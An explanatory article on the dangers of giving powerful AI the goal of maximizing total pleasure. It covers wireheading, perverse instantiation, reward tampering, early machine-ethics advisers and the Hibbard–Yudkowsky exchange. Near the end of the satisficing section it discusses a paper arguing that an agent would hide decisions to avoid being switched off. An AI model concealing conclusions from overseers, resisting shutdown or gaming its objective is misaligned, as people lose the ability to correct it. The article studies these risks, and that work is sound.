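# Maximizing total pleasure as a goal for powerful AI: the dangers, the replies and the proposed safeguards

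## What it means to make total pleasure an AI's goal

Hedonistic utilitarianism is the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total of pleasure minus pain. Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick developed the classic form of the theory between the late eighteenth and early twentieth centuries, and its prominent defenders today include Peter Singer and Torbjörn Tännsjö. Since at least 2012, researchers who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have also used it as an example of a dangerous goal. They argue that a very capable AI system trying to maximize total pleasure would stimulate human brains directly, or would replace people with matter whose only function is to feel pleasure.

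### The theory and its parts

The version at issue is hedonistic act utilitarianism, which judges each act separately. Rosenqvist (2020), in *Hedonistic Act Utilitarianism*, carefully defines it as the view that an act is right if and only if no alternative open to the agent would yield more pleasure minus pain, and that this fact is what makes the act right. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, counts eleven claims in the classical theory. Most pairs of these claims are logically independent, so a person can accept some and reject others. Four of them matter most when the agent is a machine.

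Hedonism is the claim that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself. On this view, freedom, knowledge, friendship and even staying alive matter only to the extent that they bring pleasure or prevent pain.

Summing means that the value of an outcome is the total across all the beings in it, so many small gains can outweigh one large loss. *Types of Utilitarianism*, an online textbook chapter that Richard Chappell co-wrote, accepts that preventing some very large number of mild headaches would be better than saving a life. Summing also means that the world can be improved either by making existing beings happier or by adding new happy ones. In Sinnott-Armstrong's example, a government is deciding whether to hand out free contraceptives. Without them, the population grows and crowding leaves each person worse off. But if the additional people add more pleasure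 than the others lose, the total rises and the government seems obliged to withhold the contraceptives.

Impartiality means that a given amount of pleasure counts the same whoever feels it. Nationality, date of birth and species make no difference, and if a computer program could feel pleasure, its pleasure would count too.

Maximizing means that only the best available option is right. Someone who could save 1,000 people at great personal sacrifice but saves only 999 acts wrongly, and so does someone who saves nobody. Many utilitarians find this too crude and prefer to rank acts as better or worse, or to require only that people do enough good. The strict form sets no amount of pleasure at which the agent may stop.

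### Total pleasure as a quantity

Take a possible history of the world, *w*. Let *i* range over every being that ever feels anything in that history, and *t* over moments of time. Write pᵢ(t) for the intensity of being *i*'s pleasure at moment *t*, and qᵢ(t) for the intensity of its pain. Total pleasure is then

H(w) = Σᵢ Σₜ [pᵢ(t) − qᵢ(t)]

More intense pleasure raises the score, and so does longer-lasting pleasure, because each extra moment of it adds a term to the sum. The sum covers whoever exists in *w*, so a history with none of the people now alive can score higher than one in which they all live long, contented lives.

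In *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), the economist Francis Edgeworth gave a continuous version, a triple integral of dp, dn and dt. Here dp is a just perceivable increment of pleasure, dn a sentient individual and dt an instant. Edgeworth had to assume, as an axiom, that pleasure is measurable and that a given amount of one being's pleasure equals some amount of another's. Philosophers still argue about how to make such comparisons, and a program that maximizes H needs them in numerical form, not just the rough form that people can get by with.

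No agent knows in advance which history will follow from an act. The usual remedy is to weight each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Rosenqvist works through a small case, a choice of birthday present for a child called Fiona:

| Present | If it goes well | If it goes badly | Expected pleasure minus pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candy | 10, probability 0.5 | −5, probability 0.5 | 2.5 |
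| Toy | 15, probability 0.7 | −30, probability 0.3 | 1.5 |

Candy has the higher expected value. Rosenqvist nonetheless defends the version of the theory in which an act's actual results determine whether it is right, so the toy was the right present if it would in fact have delighted Fiona. But a machine has to choose before the results occur, so in practice, making total pleasure its goal means having it choose the act with the highest expected value of H.

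Philosophers disagree about what p measures. The oldest view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) traces to John Locke among others, is that pleasure is a simple felt quality that people know directly from having it. Sidgwick looked for such a quality in his own experience and found none that all pleasures shared. He proposed instead that a pleasure is an experience that whoever is having it finds desirable simply for how it feels. Other writers identify pleasure with a short-term process in the brain. Fred Feldman takes it to be the attitude of being pleased that something is the case, which need not involve any feeling. Rosenqvist objects that a snail might feel pleasure without being able to hold such attitudes, and settles on the pleasantness of sensations multiplied by how long they last. This measure counts calm and absorbed concentration as well as food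 and sex.

These accounts agree well enough for most human purposes, but a programmer has to pick one and write it out. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) points out that no programming language contains "happiness" as a basic term. Defining happiness through other human concepts doesn't help, because the definition has to end in mathematical operators and the contents of memory registers. The machine will increase whatever the programmer's definition describes, even where that differs from happiness.

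### Criterion, decision procedure and objective

A criterion of rightness specifies what makes an act right, while a decision procedure is the method an agent uses to choose. Utilitarians have distinguished the two from the beginning. Bentham wrote that nobody should expect the calculation to precede every moral judgment. Sinnott-Armstrong compares the principle of utility to the laws of physics, which govern the flight of a golf ball although golfers do not solve equations before they swing. People who tried to calculate total pleasure before acting would waste time and make serious mistakes, so by the utilitarian's own standard they will usually do better to keep their promises, tell the truth and follow other familiar rules. *Types of Utilitarianism* reports that nobody is known to have ever defended using the theory as both the criterion and the everyday procedure.

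An AI's objective is the quantity that its designers build or train it to make as large as possible. An objective drives what a system does, so it differs from a moral criterion, which could be true even if no one acted on it. It also differs from a decision procedure, because a system with total pleasure as its objective might decide by rules of thumb, as people do. But it would follow those rules only while they gave the best expected score. Once it could confidently predict that breaking a promise would score higher, it would break the promise.

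The main utilitarian reason for sticking to rules is that humans are fallible, and this reason may not apply to machines. *Decision Procedures for Artificial Moral Agents*, a short workshop paper, argues that the right decision procedure for an agent depends on its capacities, so some artificial agents should decide in ways that humans should not. If so, the case for rules weakens as a system's predictions improve.

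Reinforcement learning, the technique of training a system to collect as much numerical reward as it can, resembles utilitarianism mainly in that both maximize something. *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) argues for a closer link, that the technique implicitly brings in "a brute form of hedonistic act utilitarianism." But designers can attach reward to anything, such as winning at chess, so it need not track anyone's pleasure. The agent also adds up its own reward, while a utilitarian adds up everyone's feelings. Safety researchers worry about a more specific kind of system, one whose objective really is H or some programmer's attempt at it.

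### Optimization strength

An optimizer is a system that searches among possible actions for the one that scores best on its objective. Its strength depends on how many possibilities it can search and how much of what it finds it can carry out. Muehlhauser and Helm wrote *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. They prefer "optimization power" to "intelligence" because people associate intelligence with good qualities and tend to assume that a cleverer machine would also be more honest or more modest. The ability to reach goals doesn't imply any of these qualities. A strong optimizer whose objective is to make paperclips will be very good at making them, and it will not stop because it has made enough.

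In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls the general claim the orthogonality thesis: more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A system could have superhuman skill of this kind and care only about counting the grains of sand on a particular island. The thesis would hold even if there were moral facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, provided that a system could plan superbly without fully grasping them. Because the thesis is only about what is possible, it does not establish which goals the methods engineers actually use will produce.

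Muehlhauser and Helm similarly describe common sense as a set of psychological adaptations that humans happen to have and that a designed mind might lack. A lack of common sense is no longer the most plausible way for things to go wrong, since systems trained on human writing already interpret vague requests fairly well. The more lasting problem is that a system may understand what its makers meant and still not act on it, because its objective refers only to pleasure. In a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While the AI is weak, it can do this only in the intended way, by giving helpful answers, showing a delightful personality and making money. As it improves, the sponsor grows more satisfied. Then it becomes capable enough to work out that electrodes in the pleasure centers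 of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully and reliably. Its objective hasn't changed, only the range of actions available to it, so good behavior from a weak system is poor evidence of how a strong one with the same goal would behave.

### The argument in four steps

Put together, these ideas give an argument with three premises and a conclusion.

1. A powerful enough system reaches a state of the world close to the best attainable by its objective.
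2. The attainable state with the most pleasure contains altered human brains or purpose-built matter, and few or no lives like ours.
3. Such a state would be a catastrophe.
4. So no one should give a powerful system this objective.

Premise 1 applies only to systems that can search widely and act on what they find. It does not apply to Jeremy, a small advice program that adds up pleasure over a few actions its user types in. The premise also assumes that the system keeps its original goal. Häggström (2014) questions this assumption in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*. Häggström thinks it unlikely, but cannot rule out, that any sufficiently advanced mind would discover objective morality and act on that instead.

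The argument for premise 2 is about efficiency. Human brains evolved to do many things, and some other arrangement could turn the energy that goes into digestion, memory or conversation into pleasure. In *Science AMA series*, an online question session, Bostrom describes an AI that fills the universe with "hedonium", matter in the best configuration for producing pleasure, and leaves out every mental faculty that pleasure does not require. Nobody can say what the best configuration would be, and Muehlhauser and Helm admit that they cannot predict exactly what such a system would do. But the premise requires only that some attainable arrangement would produce far more pleasure than ordinary human life. If only living brains can feel, the best arrangement would be some alteration of living brains. Häggström adds that if every sentient life contained more pain than pleasure, the highest attainable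 total would be zero, and the system would reach it by exterminating everything that feels. Hedonists who share Feldman's view can reject premise 2, at least if they count only pleasure taken in things that are actually true, because a brain in artificial bliss has few real friendships or achievements to be pleased about.

Premise 3 has to come from outside the theory. If the system succeeds, it produces the greatest achievable balance of pleasure over pain, which is the best available outcome by the hedonist's measure. Anyone who calls that outcome a catastrophe must appeal to something else, perhaps the deaths of everyone now alive, or the value of knowledge and love apart from how they feel. Muehlhauser and Helm appeal to intuition. People recoil from imagined worlds of maximal pleasure, which suggests that pleasure is not all they value. That is some evidence, though intuitions about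 cases so remote from experience are hard to trust. Rosenqvist, who defends hedonistic act utilitarianism against thought experiments in general, argues that people who reject the theory on such grounds have often imagined the wrong case without noticing.

The conclusion is about what to build, and a person can accept it while believing that hedonistic utilitarianism is true. For example, a utilitarian might expect programmers to get the definition of pleasure wrong and end up with a universe full of something that feels nothing. But the traditional warning that direct calculation backfires is no objection to a machine that calculates correctly. If a utilitarian grants the first two premises but denies the third, the argument gives them no reason to accept the conclusion, and their own theory gives them a strong reason to want the machine.

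## Ethical advice programs that add up pleasure, and what limits them

Very small programs that choose actions by adding up pleasure already exist. In 2004 and 2005 the computer scientists Michael Anderson and Chris Armen and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson developed one called Jeremy, after Jeremy Bentham, which advises a user on which of several actions is right. The three were among the founders of machine ethics, a field that tries to make machines behave ethically toward people. They began with hedonistic act utilitarianism because Bentham's "moral arithmetic" made it the easiest theory to program. Jeremy ranks actions by roughly the same sum as the system that safety researchers fear, but it is harmless for reasons that have little to do with the theory.

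### How Jeremy works

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes how the program Jeremy works. The user enters an action and the name of a person it affects, then picks one of five ratings, from very pleasurable to very displeasurable, and one of three likelihoods. The user repeats this for every other person affected and every other action. Jeremy converts the ratings to 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 and the likelihoods to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. It multiplies each rating by its likelihood, adds up the products for each action, and displays the action with the highest total. If two actions tie, it displays both, since they are equally right under the theory it applies.

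This version ignores how long a pleasure lasts. The Andersons later stated the algorithm in a fuller form that includes duration, measured for example in days:

Total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

The sum has one term for each person affected. It roughly estimates the expected value of H, counting only the people and effects that the user thought to enter.

Anderson and colleagues concluded that a machine could follow the theory at least as well as a human being, and perhaps better. It would do the arithmetic exactly, while people tend to estimate, and it could avoid their bias toward themselves and those close to them. An ideal version could also consider all possible actions, including those people overlook. The Andersons also imagined an adviser that would prompt its user to think about alternatives that might do more good.

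The first two advantages are real but modest, because the total is only as accurate as the ratings, and a user who favors a relative can rate that relative's pleasure higher. The third does not apply to Jeremy as built, because it considers only what someone types in. It would apply to a much more powerful program, but might not be an advantage there.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose Ana, who is 30, has a week off. She could go on holiday with her brother Ben, or stay with her sister Clara, who is recovering from an operation. She enters these figures into a version of Jeremy that uses the fuller formula:

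| Option | Ana | Ben | Clara | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday with Ben | 2 × 7 × 0.8 = 11.2 | 1 × 7 × 0.8 = 5.6 | −1 × 7 × 0.5 = −3.5 | 13.3 |
| Week with Clara | 1 × 7 × 0.5 = 3.5 | −1 × 2 × 0.5 = −1 | 2 × 7 × 0.8 = 11.2 | 13.7 |

The program advises her to visit Clara, which seems sensible. Now someone adds a third option: a surgeon puts electrodes in Ana's brain that keep her in intense pleasure for the rest of her life. At intensity 2 for 18,250 days, or fifty years, with probability 0.9, this scores

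2 × 18,250 × 0.9 = 32,850

That is about 2,400 times the score of the visit. Ben and Clara would presumably be distressed, but even if both spent ten years as miserable as the scale allows, the total would still be 18,250. If they grieved mildly (−1) for all fifty years, with the same probability of 0.9, their grief would exactly cancel Ana's pleasure. But then a fourth option, electrodes for all three, would score 98,550.

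The formula had not ruled out the electrodes. They were missing from the first list because Ana, who typed it, would never have thought to include them.

The margin is so large partly because the rows for the holiday and the visit stop after a week or less, although Ana's life goes on. If she also entered fifty years of ordinary life after the visit, at intensity 1 and probability 0.9, that would add 16,425, and the electrodes would win by only about two to one. They could not win by much more than that, because the scale stops at 2 and gives a good holiday the same intensity as the strongest pleasure a brain can produce. A scale with no upper limit would widen the margin again.

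The version of Jeremy that Anderson and colleagues built would not recommend electrodes for Ana alone. It doesn't count duration, so one person can add at most 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 to a total. The electrodes would therefore score 1.6, below the holiday's 1.9. This protection is accidental and weak, since electrodes for all three people would score 4.8 and be recommended over the holiday.

### The move to several duties

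The Andersons gave up on hedonistic act utilitarianism early. They wanted a theory that was consistent, covered every dilemma, was practical to follow and agreed with the intuitions of expert ethicists, and they thought this one could meet every requirement but the last. It could, for instance, permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. Anderson and Anderson (2011), in *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics*, add that it ignores rights and what people deserve for their past behavior. Jeremy's formula counts only future feelings, so a promise Ana made to Ben last month matters only through how he will feel if she breaks it.

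The Andersons turned instead to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who in 1930 proposed a list of duties, such as keeping promises, making amends, doing good and avoiding harm. Each duty can give way to a stronger one in a particular case. Ross offered no method except intuition for deciding which duty is stronger, so the Andersons tried to have a program learn a method from examples.

The result, MedEthEx, deals with a single dilemma. A patient has refused a recommended treatment, and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The program scores both actions on respect for the patient's autonomy, preventing harm and promoting welfare. The range of scores that the Andersons allowed gives 18 possible cases. Anderson and Anderson (2009), in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, report that they gave the program the ethicists' answers to four of them, and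 that it derived a principle giving the correct answers for the other 14. Under this principle, the health worker should try again only if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or deprive the patient of a great deal of benefit.

One of their cases shows how much the learned principle differs from adding up scores. A patient understands the risks but refuses an antibiotic for religious reasons, and the likely complications are not severe. Accepting the refusal scores 2 for autonomy, −1 for harm and −1 for welfare, a total of 0. Trying again to change the patient's mind scores −1, 1 and 1, a total of 1, so a program that added the scores would advise trying again. Medical ethicists would accept the refusal, and so does the learned principle, because the decision is fully autonomous.

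Jeremy cannot record a refusal. If Ana rejected the electrodes, Jeremy would count her objection only as a possible source of displeasure, which the electrodes would remove. MedEthEx handles refusals better, but only in 18 variants of one medical dilemma with two possible actions, which is little evidence of how a learned principle would handle options unlike any in its training.

### Which limits would survive in a capable agent

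Jeremy depends on a human for its options. A capable agent would have to find its own, because much of its usefulness comes from making plans that nobody suggested. Designers can restrict an agent to a short list of actions, as the Andersons did when they programmed Nao, a small humanoid robot, to remind patients to take their medication. According to *Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010), Nao could do little more than issue a reminder, hold off, or e-mail an overseer. That is enough for a narrow job, but an agent with so few options would hardly be general-purpose.

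A human also supplies the numbers. Anyone who finds the electrodes horrifying can rate them −2, and Jeremy will use that figure. An agent would make its own estimates, using its programmers' definition of pleasure. The programmers could require a human rating for every outcome, but nobody can rate millions of candidate plans, and people may not know how to rate an experience that no one has had.

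The short horizon also comes from the user. People enter days or weeks because they cannot see much further ahead, but the formula accepts any duration. An agent that predicted well could enter decades, and in Ana's case the long duration accounts for nearly all of the electrodes' score. A cutoff is one of several ways to weaken an optimizer, but a designer would have to add it deliberately.

Jeremy has no world model, an internal representation of what exists and what causes what. It stores "Ana" only as a label and could not work out that implanting electrodes requires a surgeon. An agent needs a world model to plan, so this limit would disappear as soon as anyone built a planning agent.

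The only limit that could remain in a more capable program is the lack of power to act. Jeremy displays its result and stops, and designers could in principle build a far more intelligent system that also only gave advice. Its users might be hard to persuade, since the main finding of *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) is that people expect such advisers to be more utilitarian and distrust the ones that are. But a person who has relied on good advice for years may stop checking it, and may not notice what a complicated plan would eventually do. This limit also disappears once people let the system carry out its own recommendations.

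### What machine ethics assumed

Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), in *Machine ethics and superintelligence*, made a general version of this criticism. They argued that work in machine ethics usually considers agents whose abilities lie between those of existing programs and those of humans, and assumes that people develop these agents step by step and that the agents operate within a human society. These assumptions make the problem much easier. Designers who proceed in small steps can fix one version before they build the next, and people who are more capable than a machine can overrule it or switch it off. Shulman and colleagues accepted that the assumptions fit the near future as it looked in 2009, but argued that they need not hold for machines with human-level abilities or greater, whose possible impact was large enough to justify studying them in advance. Yampolskiy and Fox (2013)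 made much the same complaint, adding that most papers in the field only argue about which traditional school of ethics to build in.

*Which consequentialism?* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009), a companion paper, compared a machine that follows an explicit ethical theory with human supporters of the same theory. According to LessWrong's *Moral divergence*, a summary of the paper, utilitarians disagree about a great deal, including how much each kind of experience is worth and how to combine different people's welfare, yet they recommend roughly similar actions. Shulman and colleagues thought that machines could not be expected to agree in the same way, so the choice of which version of utilitarianism to give them matters. They argued that people reach moral decisions largely through unconscious intuitions and mostly use the theory to justify those decisions afterward. A machine that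 had only the theory would lack any intuition its designers had failed to write down.

The psychology behind this is disputable, since some utilitarians have changed their lives because of arguments they found counterintuitive. But the argument depends only on the weaker claim that intuitions narrow what people consider in the first place, as they did when Ana drew up her list. The argument applies most directly to a machine that runs on an explicit formula. A system trained on large amounts of human writing would pick up many of these intuitions, though it might not be guided by them.

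The machine ethicists have a good answer to part of this, because they started with advice and did not propose an unbounded agent. Anderson and colleagues give four reasons for that choice. An adviser can serve a limited group of people in a limited set of situations. The public will accept it more easily, because humans still make the decisions. Its users can supply the data that a machine would struggle to collect. Where ethicists disagree, it can leave the decision to the user.

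A further reason, given by Susan Leigh Anderson in *Asimov's "three laws of robotics" and machine metaethics* (2007), is that the designers of an adviser don't have to decide whether the machine itself has moral standing. That question would be urgent for a hedonistic utilitarian agent, because if the machine could feel pleasure, its pleasure would have to be included in the total.

The Andersons also thought that machines should not make autonomous decisions where ethicists disagree, a rule that would presumably exclude lifelong brain stimulation. In the interview *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Michael Anderson said they had deliberately limited their research to immediate, practical concerns because most people at the time regarded the whole subject as science fiction. He added that if superintelligence arrives and people have given little thought to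 how it should treat them, they will probably have little say in the matter.

So the two sides were closer than Shulman and colleagues' criticism suggests, and the Andersons had abandoned the pleasure formula before that criticism was published. But the Andersons always regarded advice as a first step toward autonomous ethical machines, and some people were already thinking about utilitarian ones. A 2005 symposium published by the AAAI, an association of AI researchers, lists "The Utilibot Project", a paper on an autonomous mobile robot based on utilitarianism. A later essay from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute cited the Andersons' demonstration to support consequentialist ethics for future general AI, on the grounds that machines would calculate utility more reliably and impartially than people. Jeremy's success only weakly supports that conclusion, because a human had done the difficult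 parts before the calculation began.

### An agent that aims for enough

One proposal in machine ethics keeps pleasure as the goal but drops the requirement to maximize it. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* argues that artificial agents may eventually have a single duty, to "satisfice" expected welfare, or bring about enough of it. The paper describes a hypothetical medical agent, HedonMed, that would identify every course of action that is good enough, treat each of them as justified, and carry one out.

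The paper's minimal condition for a good enough action is that it makes some people happier without causing anyone unhappiness. This is more a ban on making anyone worse off than a threshold of total pleasure, and it is surprisingly strict. The holiday fails because Clara would be disappointed, and the visit fails because Ben would be. Electrodes for Ana alone also fail if her relatives grieve. Of the example's four options, only electrodes for all three people passes, provided the operations succeed. An agent that satisfices in this sense has no reason either to seek or to avoid the most intense pleasure available.

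The paper's second condition, that no informed and reasonable person could reject the choice, might help. Ana would surely reject the electrodes. But the paper also assumes that happiness is the only good thing, and on that assumption it is hard to see what reasonable ground she would have for rejecting them. If her refusal counts anyway, the protection comes from respect for what people would agree to, and the satisficing adds little.

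HedonMed would usually respect a patient's autonomy, since people are happier when they feel in control of their lives. On rare occasions it would override autonomy for the sake of welfare. When it lacked the time or information to finish its calculations, it would fall back on familiar moral rules, an idea the paper takes from the philosopher R. M. Hare. Once it had completed the calculation, it would use that result instead.

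The paper predicts that HedonMed's recommendations will become more counterintuitive over time. It argues that if the agent knew a decision would seem so inhumane that everyone involved would agree to switch it off, it would have a decisive reason not to announce that decision. It might later persuade experts to accept what they had once rejected. The threat of shutdown could restrain a weak system, because its users really could switch it off. But the users would never learn about the conclusions that should worry them most, and the restraint would end if the system became able to prevent a shutdown. The paper also departs from satisficing in its final sentence, which gives these agents only one duty, "to produce the greatest good."

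## Raising pleasure by acting on human brains

The electrodes in Ana's example have a real precedent. In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would press a lever again and again when the only reward was a weak current to certain parts of the brain. Writers on AI risk took from this the idea that a machine could raise pleasure without improving anyone's life. Wireheading humans means producing pleasure in them by acting directly on their brains, with electrodes, drugs, surgery or some method not yet invented.

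AI researchers also use "wireheading" for a different problem, more clearly called reward tampering, in which an AI interferes with its own reward signal. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) describes an example from Ring and Orseau. An agent that learns from reward can use a "delusion box" to alter its own observations, and it does so because it seeks only observed reward. Such an agent is indifferent to how anyone feels, whereas a machine that wireheads humans is still pursuing human pleasure.

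Muehlhauser and Helm set tampering aside by considering only systems whose goals refer to states of the world. Hibbard similarly recommends computing an agent's score from its internal model of the world. Basing the score on the world does not guarantee that an agent won't tamper, however. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) construct an agent whose score depends on a part of the world that includes its own distorted reward reading, and the agent still deludes itself. Even if tampering were fully prevented, people would still be at risk, because electrodes in their brains really would produce the state that scores highest. When the reward comes from people's reactions, altering a person also tampers with the reward signal.

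### What the rats did

Olds found the effect by accident, when an electrode meant for a part of the midbrain involved in sleep missed its target. According to a National Academy of Sciences memoir of Olds (2024), he was using a hand-held button to give a rat quarter-second bursts of current when he noticed that it kept returning to the place where it had received the last burst. According to his 1956 account, partly reprinted in HedWeb's *James Olds*, he could then steer the rat to almost any spot in the box by rewarding each step with a small shock. After a day without food, the rat was put in a T-shaped maze with food at the end of both arms. It stopped halfway down the right arm, where it received the current, and never went on to the food.

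In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, Olds and Milner (1954) let the rats stimulate their own brains. According to NeuWrite West's neuroscience blog post *Olds & Milner, 1954*, for three hours each press of a large lever sent current to the rat's brain, and for another half hour the lever did nothing. The experimenters recorded how many 30-second intervals contained at least one press. Four rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the middle of the brain, pressed the lever 75 to 92 percent of the time with the current on and 6 to 21 percent with it off, according to SimpleStudy's revision notes, *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*. At some other sites the current had no effect, and at a few the rats avoided it.

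The first rat that Olds gave a lever to stimulate its own brain pressed it about 700 times an hour. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reported much higher rates at other sites in the brain, often around 5,000 an hour at the back of the hypothalamus and up to 7,000 in part of the midbrain. One rat kept up more than 2,000 presses an hour for 26 hours, slept, and began again. Well-fed rats would cross a grid that shocked their feet to reach a lever, and they put up with more pain to do so than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours would to reach food.

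Olds wondered whether the pressing was only a compulsion caused by a small box, so he had rats run a maze for the current. Over four days, the average time for the first run of the day fell from more than 100 seconds to 12, although the rats had not yet received any current that day. They seemed to remember the current and go looking for it. But the effect was weaker at some sites. One rat with an electrode toward the front of the brain pressed the lever 1,000 times in a one-hour session, and still only 1,000 times when it had the lever for 24 hours.

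### Wanting and liking

These experiments measured what the rats did, which is weak evidence of how they felt. According to a psychology textbook from Macmillan Learning (2024), only the rats know what they experienced, so scientists now prefer the term "reward centers" to "pleasure centers".

Rats, like human babies, lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape at something bitter. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge used these reactions to measure liking separately from the effort an animal will make to get something. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger that many researchers once took for the brain's pleasure signal, will not feed themselves, but they still lick their lips at sugar. In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein tested whether electrodes in the hypothalamus that made rats eat also made them like food more. The rats ate more, but their reactions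 to sweet tastes were no more positive and sometimes looked more like disgust. Berridge concluded that wanting and liking depend on different brain systems, and that many of the famous electrodes may have produced mostly wanting, in which case a rat could press a lever thousands of times an hour without enjoying it.

The few human cases are hard to interpret. In now-notorious experiments at Tulane University, the psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in patients' brains. One patient, a young man known as B-19, stimulated himself more than a thousand times in a three-hour session and protested when the researchers took the device away. Heath described this as intense pleasure. Berridge has questioned that description because the reports fit a strong urge to continue at least as well as they fit pleasure. *Compulsive Thalamic Self-Stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a woman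 who had an electrode implanted for chronic pain. She spent whole days stimulating herself, neglected her family, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. At times she begged relatives to limit her access to the device, then demanded it back.

A machine that repeated Olds's experiment on people might therefore produce a world of compulsion with little pleasure, which would be a failure even by the hedonist's standard. This weakens the electrode example more than the broader argument. Berridge and his colleagues have also found small brain regions, which they call hedonic hotspots, where opioid drugs make rats like sugar more. A strong optimizer with an accurate measure of pleasure would presumably target those regions or find a better method.

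### From smiles to happiness

Perverse instantiation is Bostrom's term for meeting the letter of a goal in a way that the people who set it would reject. He illustrates it with a series of goals, which the philosopher John Danaher goes through in an essay for IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of new technologies.

The programmers first give the AI the goal "make us smile." They are thinking of jokes, but the AI paralyzes everyone's facial muscles in a permanent beaming smile because that is more efficient. They change the goal to "make us smile without directly interfering with our facial muscles," and the AI stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles. The programmers see that smiles were a poor stand-in for what they wanted, and ask the AI to "make us happy." It uses electrodes, as in Bostrom's story about the project's sponsor.

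Each time the programmers correct the goal to rule out a shortcut, the AI finds another one deeper inside the head. According to Danaher, the programmers fail to foresee these shortcuts because people's thinking filters them out. They don't consider paralysis as a way to cause smiles, just as Ana did not think to list electrodes among her plans for the week. Bostrom adds that his examples are only a small sample and that there may be shortcuts no human could think of.

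But the last step differs from the first two because electrodes that work do produce pleasure. The programmers therefore cannot complain that the AI has failed by hedonist standards, as they could if it had frozen people's faces, which gives nobody any pleasure. A hedonist who sees nothing wrong with a life of induced pleasure would not call this outcome perverse.

A commenter in *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group on Bostrom's book, proposes handling a similar case by simply telling the AI to make ten paperclips without killing people or preventing the world from going on as usual. The commenter argues that if engineers can specify "make ten paperclips", they can specify the rest as well. That may work for paperclips, although "as usual" is much harder to define than a paperclip. It works less well for happiness, because the goal is to change how people's lives feel. A condition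 strict enough to forbid every large change to people's minds might also forbid curing depression.

### Two definitions from neuroscience

Perhaps the programmers could do better with a scientific definition of pleasure. Muehlhauser and Helm consider two, and both go wrong.

One definition of pleasure relies on research by Berridge and others. On this account, pleasure is a "gloss" that brain regions called hedonic hotspots add to otherwise neutral sensations, rather than a sensation itself. An AI with this definition could use drugs, surgery or very small machines to add as much gloss as possible to everything people feel. They would go on eating, arguing and waiting for buses, and would find all of it blissful. Or the AI could rebuild their brains to attach the gloss to one experience that is easy to supply, such as lying motionless on the ground. The second plan would take fewer resources,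 because the AI wouldn't have to maintain transport and the other things ordinary life depends on.

The other definition is broader and counts any reward signal, including those in the dopamine system or a computer program. An AI with this goal could fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny minds, each with its reward signal set to the highest possible number. Whether such minds would feel anything is a question about hedonium. If Berridge is right that dopamine tracks wanting rather than pleasure, an AI that maximized dopamine signals in human brains would be maximizing craving.

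So two definitions that a careful programmer might take from the same scientific literature lead to very different worlds. Aiming to satisfy people's desires instead of giving them pleasure would not remove the problem. Muehlhauser and Helm argue that an AI could satisfy more desires by rewiring people to want only to lie on the ground than by building a utopia for the desires they already have. People's existing desires are often inconsistent and frequently conflict with other people's, problems that the rewired desires would not have.

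### Hibbard and Yudkowsky

The longest argument about a concrete proposal of this kind began with Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In 2001 he suggested building "relatively simple machines" that learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that the more intelligent machines would be rewarded when people were happy and punished when people were unhappy. Hibbard described this as giving machines unconditional love for all humans.

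Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the design would be fatal. In a 2003 exchange that appears in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003), he objected that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" or a euphoria-inducing drug would satisfy such a detector. He thought the machine would seem to work until it could physically replace people. He later replaced the mannequins in his example with microscopic smiley faces covering the galaxy.

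Hibbard (2005), in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, called the objection absurd because it assumes that people can recognize human happiness more accurately than a superintelligence can. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, wrote that Yudkowsky's hypothetical machine was intelligent enough to control the galaxy but could not tell a smiley face from a human face.

In *Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) answered that the AI would not receive its code as an instruction that it could interpret sensibly. He wrote, "The AI *is* the code." Engineers train a detector on the examples available early on, and none of them covers microscopic faces, because the young AI cannot make any. Once it can, the engineers' frowns carry very little weight against the enormous number of faces that the detector accepts. In another message in the same exchange, Hibbard replied that the problem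 was limited to a few primitive systems that fail in trivial ways.

The two were partly addressing different questions. A superintelligence would certainly be able to tell a person from a microscopic drawing, but which of them it was rewarded for would depend on the detector, which in the 2001 design comes from simpler machines. Hibbard was right that recognition would improve, and ordinary software now easily distinguishes smiley faces from people. But researchers can still construct images that fool good classifiers, and a strong optimizer would in effect be searching for them.

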